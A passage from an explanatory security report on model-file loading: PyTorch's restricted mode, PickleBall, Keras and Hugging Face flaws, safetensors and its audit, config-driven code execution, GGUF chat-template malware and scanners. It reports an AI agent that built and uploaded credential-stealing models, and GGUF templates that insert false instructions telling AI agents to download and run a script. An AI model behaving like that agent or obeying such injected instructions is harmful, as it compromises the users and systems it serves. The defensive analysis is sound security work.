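PyTorch can also list the unapproved names in a file without loading it. The list can be incomplete because some types, such as NumPy's number types, are created only while the file loads. A user who approves every name on the list may therefore get another error that she has to look up, and be tempted to set `weights_only=False` instead.

### Which setting wins

Two environment variables, which are settings that a user gives to a program from outside its code, can change the mode. PyTorch's developers offer them to people who can't edit the call sites. One, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns the restricted mode on everywhere. Its opposite, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns the mode off only where the caller left the option out. With PyTorch 2.6 or later, the results are:

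| The call site sets `weights_only` to | Neither variable | Variable forcing the mode on | Variable turning the mode off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | restricted | restricted | unrestricted |
| `True` | restricted | restricted | restricted |
| `False` | unrestricted | restricted | unrestricted |

In the hypothetical group of 100 packages, forcing restricted mode on restricts all 40 that load files. Turning it off leaves 30 unrestricted, but the ten whose code specifies restricted mode stay protected.

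The two variables probably work differently because a mistake with one is easier to notice. If a user forces the restricted mode on for a program that doesn't work with it, a load fails and she sees an error. If the opposite variable could override `True`, it could silently remove protection that a developer had deliberately given her users. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred allowlists for the same reason, because people notice when access is wrongly refused.

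The weaker variable can still do harm, because someone who sets it for one old file and forgets about it undoes the new default for every program she starts with that setting. The stronger variable does not protect servers that unpickle messages, and it would stop Flair's models from loading in order to protect the user.

The new default also has an exception in the code. It does not apply when the caller supplies a replacement for Python's pickle module.

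### Harmless files that the mode refuses

Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restricted mode would block existing models. They were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. Without loading the files, they listed the functions and classes each one would import and compared these with the list PyTorch allows by default.

In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one file referred to something that wasn't on the list. People and automated systems downloaded from those repositories 79.6 million times in a month, up to a fifth of all downloads from pickle-only repositories. So this drawback affects models that people use heavily.

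The count probably overstates the inconvenience somewhat, because it includes any repository with even one refused file. Kellas and colleagues also noticed fine-tuned language models whose publishers had added a pickle file of training settings, which is not needed to run the model.

The 219 repositories needed only 36 names that PyTorch's list lacked, many of them from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library. That is few enough to review, but Kellas and colleagues did not assess which would be safe to approve for everybody, and a longer default list gives attackers more to exploit.

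For files that hold whole models, PyTorch's developers recommend `weights_only=False` if the user trusts the source, rather than extending the list of allowed classes. This is sensible for a researcher opening her own file from 2021, and it is hard to see what else they could recommend, since no central list can include every class people have written. But users who follow this advice learn to get past the error by turning the protection off.

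PyTorch's notice also points developers to TorchFix, which finds calls that omit the `weights_only` option. A call that sets `weights_only=False` would pass that check. The tool is meant to help developers avoid a surprise when they upgrade rather than to get them to load files safely.

### PickleBall's list for each library

Kellas and colleagues proposed giving each library its own list of what a model file may use. They reasoned that a genuine Flair file should need only what Flair's classes need, which anyone can work out from Flair's source code before opening the file. Their tool, PickleBall, generates the list and enforces it.

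PickleBall starts with the class of model that the library's loading function returns and keeps a queue of classes to examine. It treats each class in one of two ways:

- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall allows files to import and call the function that the method returns. It adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall allows files to import it but not to call it as a function. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

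The process ends when the queue is empty. For an invented class, `Labeller`, which has a vocabulary and a tensor of weights, it would go roughly like this:

| Class examined | Files may import | Files may call | Added to the queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `Labeller` | `Labeller` | | `Vocabulary`, tensor |
| `Vocabulary`, which has `__reduce__` | `Vocabulary` | `Vocabulary` | list and text, which need no imports |
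| tensor | PyTorch's functions for rebuilding tensors | the same functions | |

A function that runs operating-system commands never gets onto the list, because no part of a `Labeller` needs one.

The list of allowed imports can be too short, because Python lets a program add attributes to an object at any time and the source code may not show them. To allow for this, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder for any import that isn't on the list and continues loading. An error occurs only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Many of the missing items are records of the model's training, which a program that only runs the model never uses.

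Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted mode on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries:

| Library | Models | Loaded by the restricted mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sentence-transformers | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Eleven other libraries | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
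| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

The restricted mode loaded every model from twelve of the libraries and none from the other four. This helps explain why maintainers switch it off permanently, since it stops those four libraries from working. The developer of the search page would not notice the mode, because all 76 sentence-transformers models load.

Most of PickleBall's 51 failures were on YOLO models whose files use inconsistent names for the library's classes. Better engineering could probably fix that. PickleBall also failed on two speech models that the restricted mode had loaded, because they open another pickle file while running, which PickleBall blocked.

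Both loaders stopped all 84 malicious files in the test. Earlier studies had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. All 84 call functions that neither loader's allowlist permits. This is good evidence that the loaders stop the kinds of attack seen so far, but nobody designed these files to defeat an allowlist. An attacker who studied an allowlist might find permitted functions that do harm when called in an unusual order or with unusual arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack and leave open whether one is possible.

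PickleBall's lists of permitted imports are also long. The Flair list has 1,186 entries, while the real Flair models used 34. The sentence-transformers list has 1,087, and the real models used five. The lists of functions that a file may call are much shorter, with 61 to 64 entries for every library. An auditor could read about 60 functions in reasonable time, but checking a thousand classes that a file may create objects from is a larger job, even though the loader doesn't run their usual set-up code.

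PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to write a list for a library, and has to repeat this only when the library changes. Loading a model took a median of 1.75% longer than with an unrestricted loader. Kellas and colleagues measured this with Python's slower version of the pickle machine, so the difference may be larger for programs that use the fast one. They also had to edit five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

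They hope maintainers will publish a list with each release. Users can also generate the list themselves, which matters because Flair's maintainers did not answer HiddenLayer's two emails.

### Flaws in the restricted mode

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a PyTorch flaw that let a file run commands on the user's machine even with `weights_only=True`. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 and affected versions up to and including 2.5.1. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed it, and the advisory appeared eleven weeks later, on 18 April 2025.

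People who upgraded for the new default therefore also got the fix. The flaw was worse for careful users of older versions, who had turned the mode on and had reason to believe it protected them. Coqui's merged change, for example, turned the mode on but accepted PyTorch 2.4, which had the flaw.

According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader also did not properly check some instructions or confirm that a file held as much data as it declared. A malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly use this to run code. The flaw, CVE-2026-24747, had a severity score of 8.8. PyTorch (2026) released the repaired version, 2.10, on 21 January, six days before the advisory.

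An attacker using the 2026 flaw did not need to call a forbidden function. The allowlist controls which functions a file can call, but the code that rebuilds tensors still has to handle sizes, positions and quantities chosen by whoever made the file. A mistake in that code can be dangerous however short the allowlist is.

PyTorch's developers acknowledge that the restricted mode doesn't protect against denial of service, so a file can still crash a program or use up its resources. They try to prevent memory corruption but warn that it might still be possible, either during loading or later, when the program uses an object that loaded without trouble.

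A sparse tensor saves space by storing only the non-zero numbers and their positions. A false position could make a program read or write outside the tensor's memory. According to the reference page for PyTorch's `torch.load`, the restricted mode now checks every position in a sparse tensor, which slows loading for large files. The page still warns against loading untrusted files. Given that warning and the flaws, the mode limits the damage when somebody ignores the advice but doesn't replace it.

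### Keras's safe mode

Keras's `safe_mode` blocks Lambda layers by default. No flaw in it had received a CVE number before Digregorio and colleagues examined the code by hand, work that led to four CVEs.

| CVE number | Severity | What safe mode failed to stop | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 | A model's JSON description could name Python functions outside Keras, and the loader would run them | Keras 3.9 limits imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly its own |
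| CVE-2025-8747 | 8.6 | A file could misuse Keras's own functions to download other files | A stricter test of what a file may use, and a denylist of certain Keras functions |
| CVE-2025-9906 | 8.6 | A file could misuse Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | The same repair |
| CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 | Safe mode had no effect on the older HDF5 files | Keras 3.11.3 applies safe mode to them |

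(Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog reported the download flaw independently.)

Keras's safe mode blocked Lambda layers in the format it covered, but the developers had not thought enough about the rest of the loader, which could import functions by name from a JSON description. The allowlist in version 3.9 closed that route but allowed nearly everything inside Keras, including some functions that an attacker could use. Like any denylist, the one added later leaves available any harmful function that its developers overlooked. The accompanying rule is stronger because it accepts only the kinds of objects that Keras is meant to save.

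Google's security team declined to treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary and told the researchers that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". That seems too broad if it includes loaders that can only rebuild arrays, but it fits Keras, whose files are meant to describe whole models, including custom parts.

An option with a reassuring name can also make people less careful. Digregorio and colleagues asked survey participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running each loading script. The average was 4.5 with Keras's safe mode off and 7.8 with it on, when only eight of the 53 participants still worried about arbitrary code execution. Turning on PyTorch's option raised the average only from 5.9 to 7.0, and 13 participants still worried.

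Some of that comfort is reasonable, because safe mode does remove an obvious danger. But people put more trust in the option with more known gaps than in PyTorch's. Part of the reason may be the survey's statement that PyTorch users would need to get the model's code separately, perhaps from someone else. The survey also measured only how people feel about a script, not what they would load. Python's developers removed pickle's own safety check partly because they worried about this kind of misplaced trust.

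### Hugging Face's switch for custom code

Some publishers on Hugging Face include Python code with their models, often because Transformers has no built-in support for the model's architecture. The `trust_remote_code` option controls whether the library may download and run that code, and it is off by default. Many organisations rely on this setting when they test models from strangers. In June and July 2026, security companies published several ways to bypass it, none of which needed a pickle file.

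Pluto Security disclosed CVE-2026-4372 on 4 June. A value in a model's configuration file could make Transformers download code from another repository and run it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026). The user saw no warning. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports Pluto's estimate that people downloaded the vulnerable versions 232 million times in the six months before the fix.

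That figure is a poor measure of how many machines were at risk, because the flaw worked only if an optional package called kernels was also installed, and automated systems account for many downloads. OSV lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, while Pluto found that the flaw first appeared in 4.56.0, released in August 2025. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, a month after Pluto's report and three months before the flaw became public.

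Another flaw, in version 5.2.0, concerned LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records that the library replaced the user's `trust_remote_code` setting with the value in the model's own configuration file, so the model's publisher decided whether its code was trusted.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating and similar models, had the same option with a different fault. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws that the company Zafran Security published on 27 July under three CVE numbers. The library ran its check and loaded code at different points. If the files changed in between, or the library found code by a route that the check didn't examine, the code ran anyway.

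According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, the developers had put the check in the step that downloads a model. Any route that skipped the download also skipped the check, so a model already saved on the user's disk could get past it. Version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zafran also reported a related flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged.

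Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers these cases more directly than their principle of fail-safe defaults. The default was correct in all of them, since the library refused custom code unless the user agreed, but the library didn't ask for that agreement on every path that could load code. Digregorio and colleagues found a similar fault in Skops, the scikit-learn library that asks users to approve unfamiliar names. In two cases its loader checked one name and then used another.

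PyTorch's developers have since tightened a comparable default. PyTorch Hub loads models by running Python code from GitHub repositories, and until recently it ran code from unknown repositories after showing only a warning. As of version 2.11, it asks the user to confirm first, according to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*. This is better than a warning that is easy to miss, but the user still has to judge whether the code is safe.

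### What a safe default buys when the loader stays large

PyTorch's new default protected people who only upgraded, as long as their packages left the option unset. Attackers on model hubs have mostly used files that reference a dangerous function directly, and the restricted loader rejects those even if nobody has reported the file. The protection causes almost no inconvenience for anyone who loads state dicts.

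A restricted mode also means that some attacks count as bugs, which developers will fix. People have argued since 2020 about whether scikit-learn's `joblib.load` has a vulnerability, because the function does what its documentation describes. Both flaws in PyTorch's restricted mode have CVE numbers and fixed versions that users can install. This benefit depends on the developers committing to keep the mode secure.

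The remaining risk depends on whether the safer default removes the dangerous code or only puts a check in front of it. Log4j 2.15.0 left the code for message placeholders in the library, and researchers soon found another way to reach it. The Keras, Transformers and Diffusers loaders can also still import or download code and run it, so an attacker who finds one way around the check can do anything the loader can.

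PyTorch's restricted loader has a safer design because it can't import anything, but CVE-2025-32434 shows that this doesn't guarantee safety. The number of flaws found in each library is weak evidence about which is safest, because it depends on how many researchers looked. The type of flaw is better evidence. To exploit PyTorch's 2026 flaw, an attacker had to corrupt memory, while the Hugging Face flaws could be exploited through an ordinary feature of the library.

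The Transformers case also shows that a safe default can become inadequate as a library grows. The `trust_remote_code` check had not changed, but version 4.56.0 added a new way for the library to fetch code, and the developers did not connect it to the check. Libraries like these grow quickly. PyTorch 2.6 alone contained 3,892 commits, or recorded changes, from 520 contributors. Most of those commits probably had nothing to do with loading files, but someone has to notice the few that did.

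## Does a file format that holds only data remove the risk?

A restricted loader has to allow or block each function that a file names. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a data-only format whose files can't name functions, so its loader doesn't need this check. The format works well for this purpose, but it covers only the weights, and a published model usually includes other files.

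### Inside a safetensors file

docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the library's reference page, describes a layout with three parts:

| Part | Size | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Header length | 8 bytes | A whole number, N, with its least significant byte first |
| Header | N bytes, at most 100 MB | JSON text giving each array's name, number type, shape and position |
| Data | The rest of the file | The numbers themselves, one array after another |

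According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the 100 MB limit prevents malformed files from using up a computer's memory while the loader reads the header.

The example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes a 2 by 2 array called "embedding". PyTorch normally uses 4 bytes for each number, so the array needs 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes. A file holding only this array could have the following header:

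```json
{"embedding":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

`F32` means a 32-bit (4-byte) floating-point number. The two offsets are positions relative to the start of the data, and the second is the position just after the array's last byte. The header is 65 characters long, so the file begins with the number 65, stored in 8 bytes. The whole file is 8 + 65 + 16 = 89 bytes, or slightly more if the program that writes it pads the header with spaces.

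The header gives each array's size twice, once through its shape and number type and once through its offsets. The loader computes both sizes and rejects the file if they differ. It also requires each array to start where the previous one ended, and the last one to end where the file ends.

| Change to the example | What the loader calculates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape becomes 2 by 3, offsets stay the same | The array needs 24 bytes, but the offsets span 16 | Refused |
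| Offsets become 0 and 12 | The array needs 16 bytes, but the offsets span 12 | Refused |
| Four extra bytes at the end of the file | The header accounts for 16 bytes of data, but there are 20 | Refused |
| A second array, 2 by 3, at offsets 20 to 44 | The second array should start at 16 | Refused |
| A second array, 2 by 3, at offsets 16 to 40 | The array needs 24 bytes and the offsets span 24 | Accepted |

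A safetensors loader is an example of economy of mechanism. It reads a length, parses some JSON, does some arithmetic and puts numbers in memory. An independent loader on Hex, the package site for the programming language Elixir, separates the three parts of the file in one five-line statement. An auditor has to read only code like this and a JSON parser to find out what a safetensors file can make a program do.

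### What the format gives up

A state dict fits the format because it is a set of named tensors. A whole saved model and the `Vocabulary` object do not fit, though the developer of `Vocabulary` could put the list of words in a JSON file beside the weights. Flair's developers could likewise split their embeddings file, putting the state dict in safetensors and the other ten items in JSON. They would have to write code to save, find and read the extra file, whereas `torch.save` saves everything in one line.

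Two arrays in a safetensors file also can't share stored numbers, because each has to start where the previous one ended. PyTorch gives the example of a tensor holding the numbers 1 to 9 and a second tensor made up of the even ones. A safetensors file would have to store the even numbers twice, or leave out the second tensor and rely on the program to rebuild it. Many language models use one set of weights in two layers, so developers who convert them have to check that the result still behaves like the original.

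In return, a program can use the header to find any array and read it without loading the rest, which helps when several processors each need part of a large model. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* puts loading at around 100 times faster than with other formats on an ordinary processor. EleutherAI, a research group, was one of the format's sponsors, and the speed-up won't be that large for every model and machine.

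### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings. They rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and couldn't determine the severity of the other.

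One medium-severity finding was that the loader accepted extra data after the last array. An attacker could append a second file in another format, and two programs could then load different models from what looked like one file. The audit report is itself an example of this trick, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing four sample files.

Another medium-severity finding was that the loader multiplied an array's dimensions without checking whether the result was too large for the number type used to store it. For example, a counter that goes up to 255 and then restarts from zero would record a 16 by 17 array, which has 272 numbers, as having 16. A file could therefore declare an enormous array and still pass the size check with very little data.

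The last medium finding was that few of the library's tests used malformed or hostile files, although the tests ran more than 87% of its lines of code.

One low-severity finding was that JSON has no firm rule for a header that lists the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file. Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry, and a popular parser for the language Go takes the first. Two programs could therefore load different numbers from the same file, even though both were working normally.

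The finding of undetermined severity was in the script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The script opened files with `torch.load` without its restricted mode, so converting a malicious file would run the attacker's code. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. The company also offered conversion as an online service. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) reports that in February 2024 researchers at HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack this service through the same call.

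By 26 April 2023 Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It kept support for arrays with no elements, because PyTorch produces them and refusing them broke existing models.

The auditors rated the library "weak" on arithmetic, data handling and documentation but "strong" on memory safety. It is written in Rust, which normally stops a program that tries to read outside an array. The arithmetic error could therefore crash a program, but Dahlgren and colleagues did not find a way to turn it into code execution. PyTorch's 2026 flaw also came from trusting sizes in a file, but it let an attacker corrupt memory.

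The safetensors library also has no configuration options, so it has no unrestricted mode. In PyTorch, a maintainer can turn off the restricted mode to make an error go away, as Flair's did.

Two of the auditors' larger recommendations were to replace JSON with a custom binary layout and to add a signature and version number at the start of each file. The format still uses JSON and still begins with the header's length, possibly because either change would have made new files unreadable to older programs.

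EleutherAI claims more in its headline than two people could establish in a week, although it concedes in the article that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. They could still review the central code closely in that time because there was so little of it, which would not have been possible for a library as large as PyTorch.

### Adoption on Hugging Face

To see how publishers responded to safetensors, Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 model repositories that predated the format and were still active in 2024. In these repositories, only 9% of the commits that added or changed model files added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of those came from Hugging Face's conversion tool. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files.

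The conversion tool makes a safetensors copy of a model and sends the repository's owner a request to add it. Across 35,094 repositories, owners had accepted 13.9% of these requests and left 83.5% open. The share accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Hugging Face's staff accepted 93% of requests, so knowing and trusting the tool helped.

The open requests are weak evidence that publishers rejected the format. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received requests they hadn't asked for, possibly for models they no longer checked. Where people discussed a request, they mainly worried about whether the converted model still worked, and some reported corrupted files or worse results. The format stores numbers unchanged, so conversion errors, such as mishandled shared weights, are a more likely cause than the format itself.

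Speed, as well as security, was a reason to switch to safetensors. One developer wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files loaded much faster. This is encouraging for fail-safe defaults, because people adopt a safe option more readily when it also saves them time.

These figures end in August 2024 and come from older repositories. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that by April 2026 safetensors was the default format for distributing models on the company's hub. Qin and colleagues found a much lower share of pickle among popular new models, which is consistent with that.

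A safetensors copy of a model protects only people whose programs load it. In 2023, Hugging Face's Transformers library used the safetensors file if a repository had one and the safetensors package was installed. That preference is sensible, but the publisher decides which files to upload, so an attacker can leave out the safetensors copy.

On 8 April 2026 the project joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which now holds its trademark, code repository and governance. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. The separation matters more now that Nvidia has bought Hugging Face (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Nvidia did not acquire the format with the company, but it may still influence the maintainers it employs.

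PyTorch had not adopted safetensors in April. Hugging Face wrote only that it was working with PyTorch's developers so that the format "may be used within PyTorch core". A quotation in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) describes the move as a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default". Neither announcement included a date or a commitment to stop writing pickle in `torch.save`, and it is unclear how far the work has progressed since.

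### Settings that name code

Weights alone aren't enough to rebuild a model, so publishers of safetensors models usually put settings such as the number, size and kinds of layers in a separate JSON file. Some put them in an optional part of the safetensors header that holds text labels and values.

In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three libraries that ran code named in such settings. All three passed the settings to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra has a function that takes a class name and arguments, imports the class and calls it with them. Settings that named `labels.Vocabulary` and listed "cat" and "dog" would produce the same object as the pickle file in the earlier example, in much the same way.

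Hydra's function accepts the name of any Python function or class. The libraries' developers wanted only to build parts of a model, but a publisher could name something harmful instead.

| Library | Purpose | Where the settings were | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeMo, from NVIDIA | Building many kinds of AI model | A settings file packed together with the weights | Version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS, from Salesforce | Forecasting from data over time | A JSON file beside the safetensors weights | July 2025 |
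| FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | Processing images | A JSON file, or the safetensors header itself | June 2025 |

FlexTok is the clearest case, because the dangerous text could be inside a valid safetensors file. The safetensors loader correctly treated it as plain text, but FlexTok then decoded it and passed it to Hydra. Log4j had the same fault with logged messages.

NeMo's developers fixed the flaw with an allowlist. Their code checks the name against approved packages, then imports the item and checks that it is an expected class or comes from an expected module. The second check is necessary because Python code can often reach the same function under several names. Hydra's developers instead wrote a denylist of dangerous names, which Unit 42 found easy to evade. Hydra's documentation warns people not to rely on the denylist alone.

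NVIDIA and Salesforce each issued a CVE number, both rated high severity. By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used the flaws. It also counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, nearly 50 of which use Hydra in some way. It is unknown how many of those pass untrusted settings to Hydra, so 50 is an upper limit on how many might share the fault through it, and the real number is probably lower.

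Unit 42 judges that Hugging Face's main libraries handle settings more safely because they accept only simple JSON values and pass them to a fixed set of classes. The settings-file flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, was an exception to that design.

### Repositories that include programs

Attackers can also exploit `trust_remote_code`, which lets a library run Python files that publishers upload with their weights, so the format of the weights hardly matters in that case.

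ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that JFrog reported on 24 November 2026. A new account uploaded what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama model, but its settings file pointed to Python files that stole passwords and access keys. The attacker also put the same code into two pickle files and tried another route through the chat template, the text that arranges a conversation for the model to read.

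Existing defaults would have stopped two of these routes. PyTorch 2.6 or later does not load the pickle files, and Transformers processes chat templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocked this attempt. Some other servers process templates without a sandbox. The Python files would run for anyone who had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

Five hours later the same account uploaded another model, this time with no weights. It had no pickle file, so it would have been just as dangerous if the whole industry had already moved to safetensors. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. An AI agent had apparently built and uploaded the models, and the investigators knew a good deal about the attacker because the agent tested its first model on its own machine and published its own keys.

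A larger incident in May required no special loading option. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and used a nearly identical description. It included a Python script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The repository was among the most popular on the site and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Only people who ran the script were in danger, and their number is unknown.

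### Templates and hidden data in GGUF files

GGUF files, which people use mainly to run language models on their own computers, contain more than safetensors files do. Besides the model's weights and a description of the model, a GGUF file usually includes a chat template. This is a small program, written in the Jinja language, that combines the user's messages and the model's replies into one continuous text for the model to read before each new answer.

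The template therefore runs every time someone uses the model, and few users read it. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and nearly all of them had a template.

In November, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported on a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five were malicious, with 2,428 downloads between them. Düzgün was looking for tricks that involve GGUF files, so it is more useful to compare the five with the 226,310 repositories that contained a GGUF file, a count Faisal (2026) gives in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. About one in 45,000 of those repositories was malicious.

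Two of the five files contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The uploader had hidden it after the last tensor, in a part of the file that programs running GGUF models never read. The hidden program did nothing on its own. Several days after the first upload, the attacker changed the chat templates so that the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start it. A user still had to copy and run that command.

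The other three files were copies of one small model and targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained certain ordinary words, the template inserted false instructions telling the agent to download and run a script.

None of the five could run an attacker's program just by being loaded, so the earlier view that GGUF gives no way to inject code still holds for loading. For the same reason, "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong. The 2,428 downloads include automated ones, and nobody knows how many people ran the command.

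Trail of Bits had warned in 2023 about data after the last array in safetensors files. Hugging Face then changed the loader to refuse such files, which takes one comparison. Programs that run GGUF models ignore the extra data, which left space for an 11-megabyte program. A strict safetensors loader would have refused both files. It would not have helped with the templates, because publishers of safetensors models also distribute templates, in other files in the repository.

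Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but copies of removed files can remain available elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. Its digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious file, and the page showed 173 downloads.

### Mistakes in the code that reads the file

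A data-only file can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Suppose a file gives the length of a piece of text as 1,000 bytes, but the text is only ten bytes long. A C or C++ program that doesn't check the number may read 990 bytes of unrelated memory, or write past the space it has set aside. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to run their own code. This risk is greater for GGUF readers than for safetensors readers, because GGUF files contain more kinds of values and one widely used reader, in the llama.cpp project, is written in C++.

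*Illegal or restricted content*, a discussion on Hugging Face, describes a milder flaw in llama.cpp's separate Python reader. The C++ reader limits the length of each string or list, but the Python reader did not apply the same limits. According to the researcher who published the flaw, a 44-byte file could therefore declare absurd lengths and crash a program. Another user had reported his demonstration file as malicious but later withdrew the complaint. This is only the researcher's account, and it does not describe a way to run code.

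The two readers accepted different files as valid, much as JSON parsers differ in how they handle repeated names in a safetensors header. A short specification makes such differences rarer, but each new reader can have its own bugs. A safetensors reader written in C++, for example, lacks the memory safety that Rust gives Hugging Face's version.

### Where each risk goes

Replacing a pickle file with a safetensors file has different effects on different risks:

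| Risk | Effect of the change | Who has to deal with what is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights file calls a function as it loads | Removed | Nobody |
| The weights file exploits a bug in the loader | Much reduced | Developers of safetensors readers |
| Somebody opens an old pickle file to convert it | Concentrated in one step | Whoever does the conversion |
| Settings name code to run | Sometimes created, as developers move objects out of pickle | Developers of libraries that read the settings |
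| The repository includes harmful Python files | Unchanged | Users and the developers of options such as `trust_remote_code` |
| A chat template gives harmful instructions | Unchanged | Developers of the programs that run templates, and users |
| The numbers describe a model that behaves badly | Unchanged | Whoever tests the model |

Unit 42's cases show why settings sometimes become more dangerous. Researchers need to describe complicated models, but a format that stores only arrays has no place for those descriptions. If they put the descriptions in JSON and write a general-purpose system that builds objects by name, they recreate pickle's central feature. A library that accepts only a few settings, such as the number and size of layers, avoids this.

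Even when a model needs custom code, moving that code out of the weights file helps. A Python file in a repository is readable text, and Transformers asks before running it, while an unrestricted pickle loader runs code without asking. The developer of the search page gains the most, because a sentence-comparison model normally needs no custom code. If its weights are in safetensors and `trust_remote_code` stays off, an attacker using that model would mainly have to exploit mistakes in how her libraries read its settings and other data files.

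## What can scanning, signing and isolation add?

Many popular models are available only as pickle files, so anyone who needs one of those models has to open a pickle file or find someone else who will. They can scan the file before opening it, check who made it, or open it somewhere it can do little damage. A company can also keep an inventory of its software and models so that it knows where to look when somebody reports a flaw, though none of these measures changes what a pickle file can do.

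### How scanners judge a file

A model scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the names of the functions and classes the file would import against a list. The `Vocabulary` file from the earlier example imports only `labels.Vocabulary`. A scanner with a denylist of dangerous names passes the file and one with an allowlist of safe names flags it, because the class is on neither list.

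Hugging Face's hub uses PickleScan, which combines both kinds of list. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the company scans every uploaded file, shows a pickle file's imports next to it and highlights the suspicious ones. It warns that scanning is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis.

The hub also runs scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Digregorio and colleagues found that the label users see is the most severe one any scanner gives, so one overcautious scanner can decide it. JFrog's scanner is supposed to analyse any code it finds before judging it because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, such code "is not always malicious". In Digregorio and colleagues' tests, it still labelled Keras models with harmless Lambda layers "unsafe".

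Most scanners rely at least partly on denylists, which Saltzer and Schroeder advised against in 1975. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains that a complete denylist would have to cover every dangerous import in virtually every Python library. Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past scanners, including those on Hugging Face.

Trail of Bits' scanner, Fickling, uses an allowlist of imports. Its developers approve an import only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, import anything else, or start further deserialisation. They built the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories, which mostly use the same few imports. In their own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones.

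### The DITTO comparison

In October 2026 Qin and colleagues published a test of Fickling, PickleScan, ModelScan (which mainly uses a denylist) and their own scanner, DITTO. They designed DITTO to judge what a file does with an import, because the import's name alone is often not enough to tell whether the file is safe. For example, many image models made with the YOLO software use a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker could use the same function, so the other three scanners flag it even in harmless files.

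DITTO works through a file's instructions but replaces anything that isn't on PyTorch's allowlist with an inert stand-in. It records what the file would have done with each replaced item, then drops the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90%. A language model reads the rest and decides whether the file is only rebuilding a model. For the `Vocabulary` file, the remaining record would show a call to a class with a list of two words.

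The benchmark has 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

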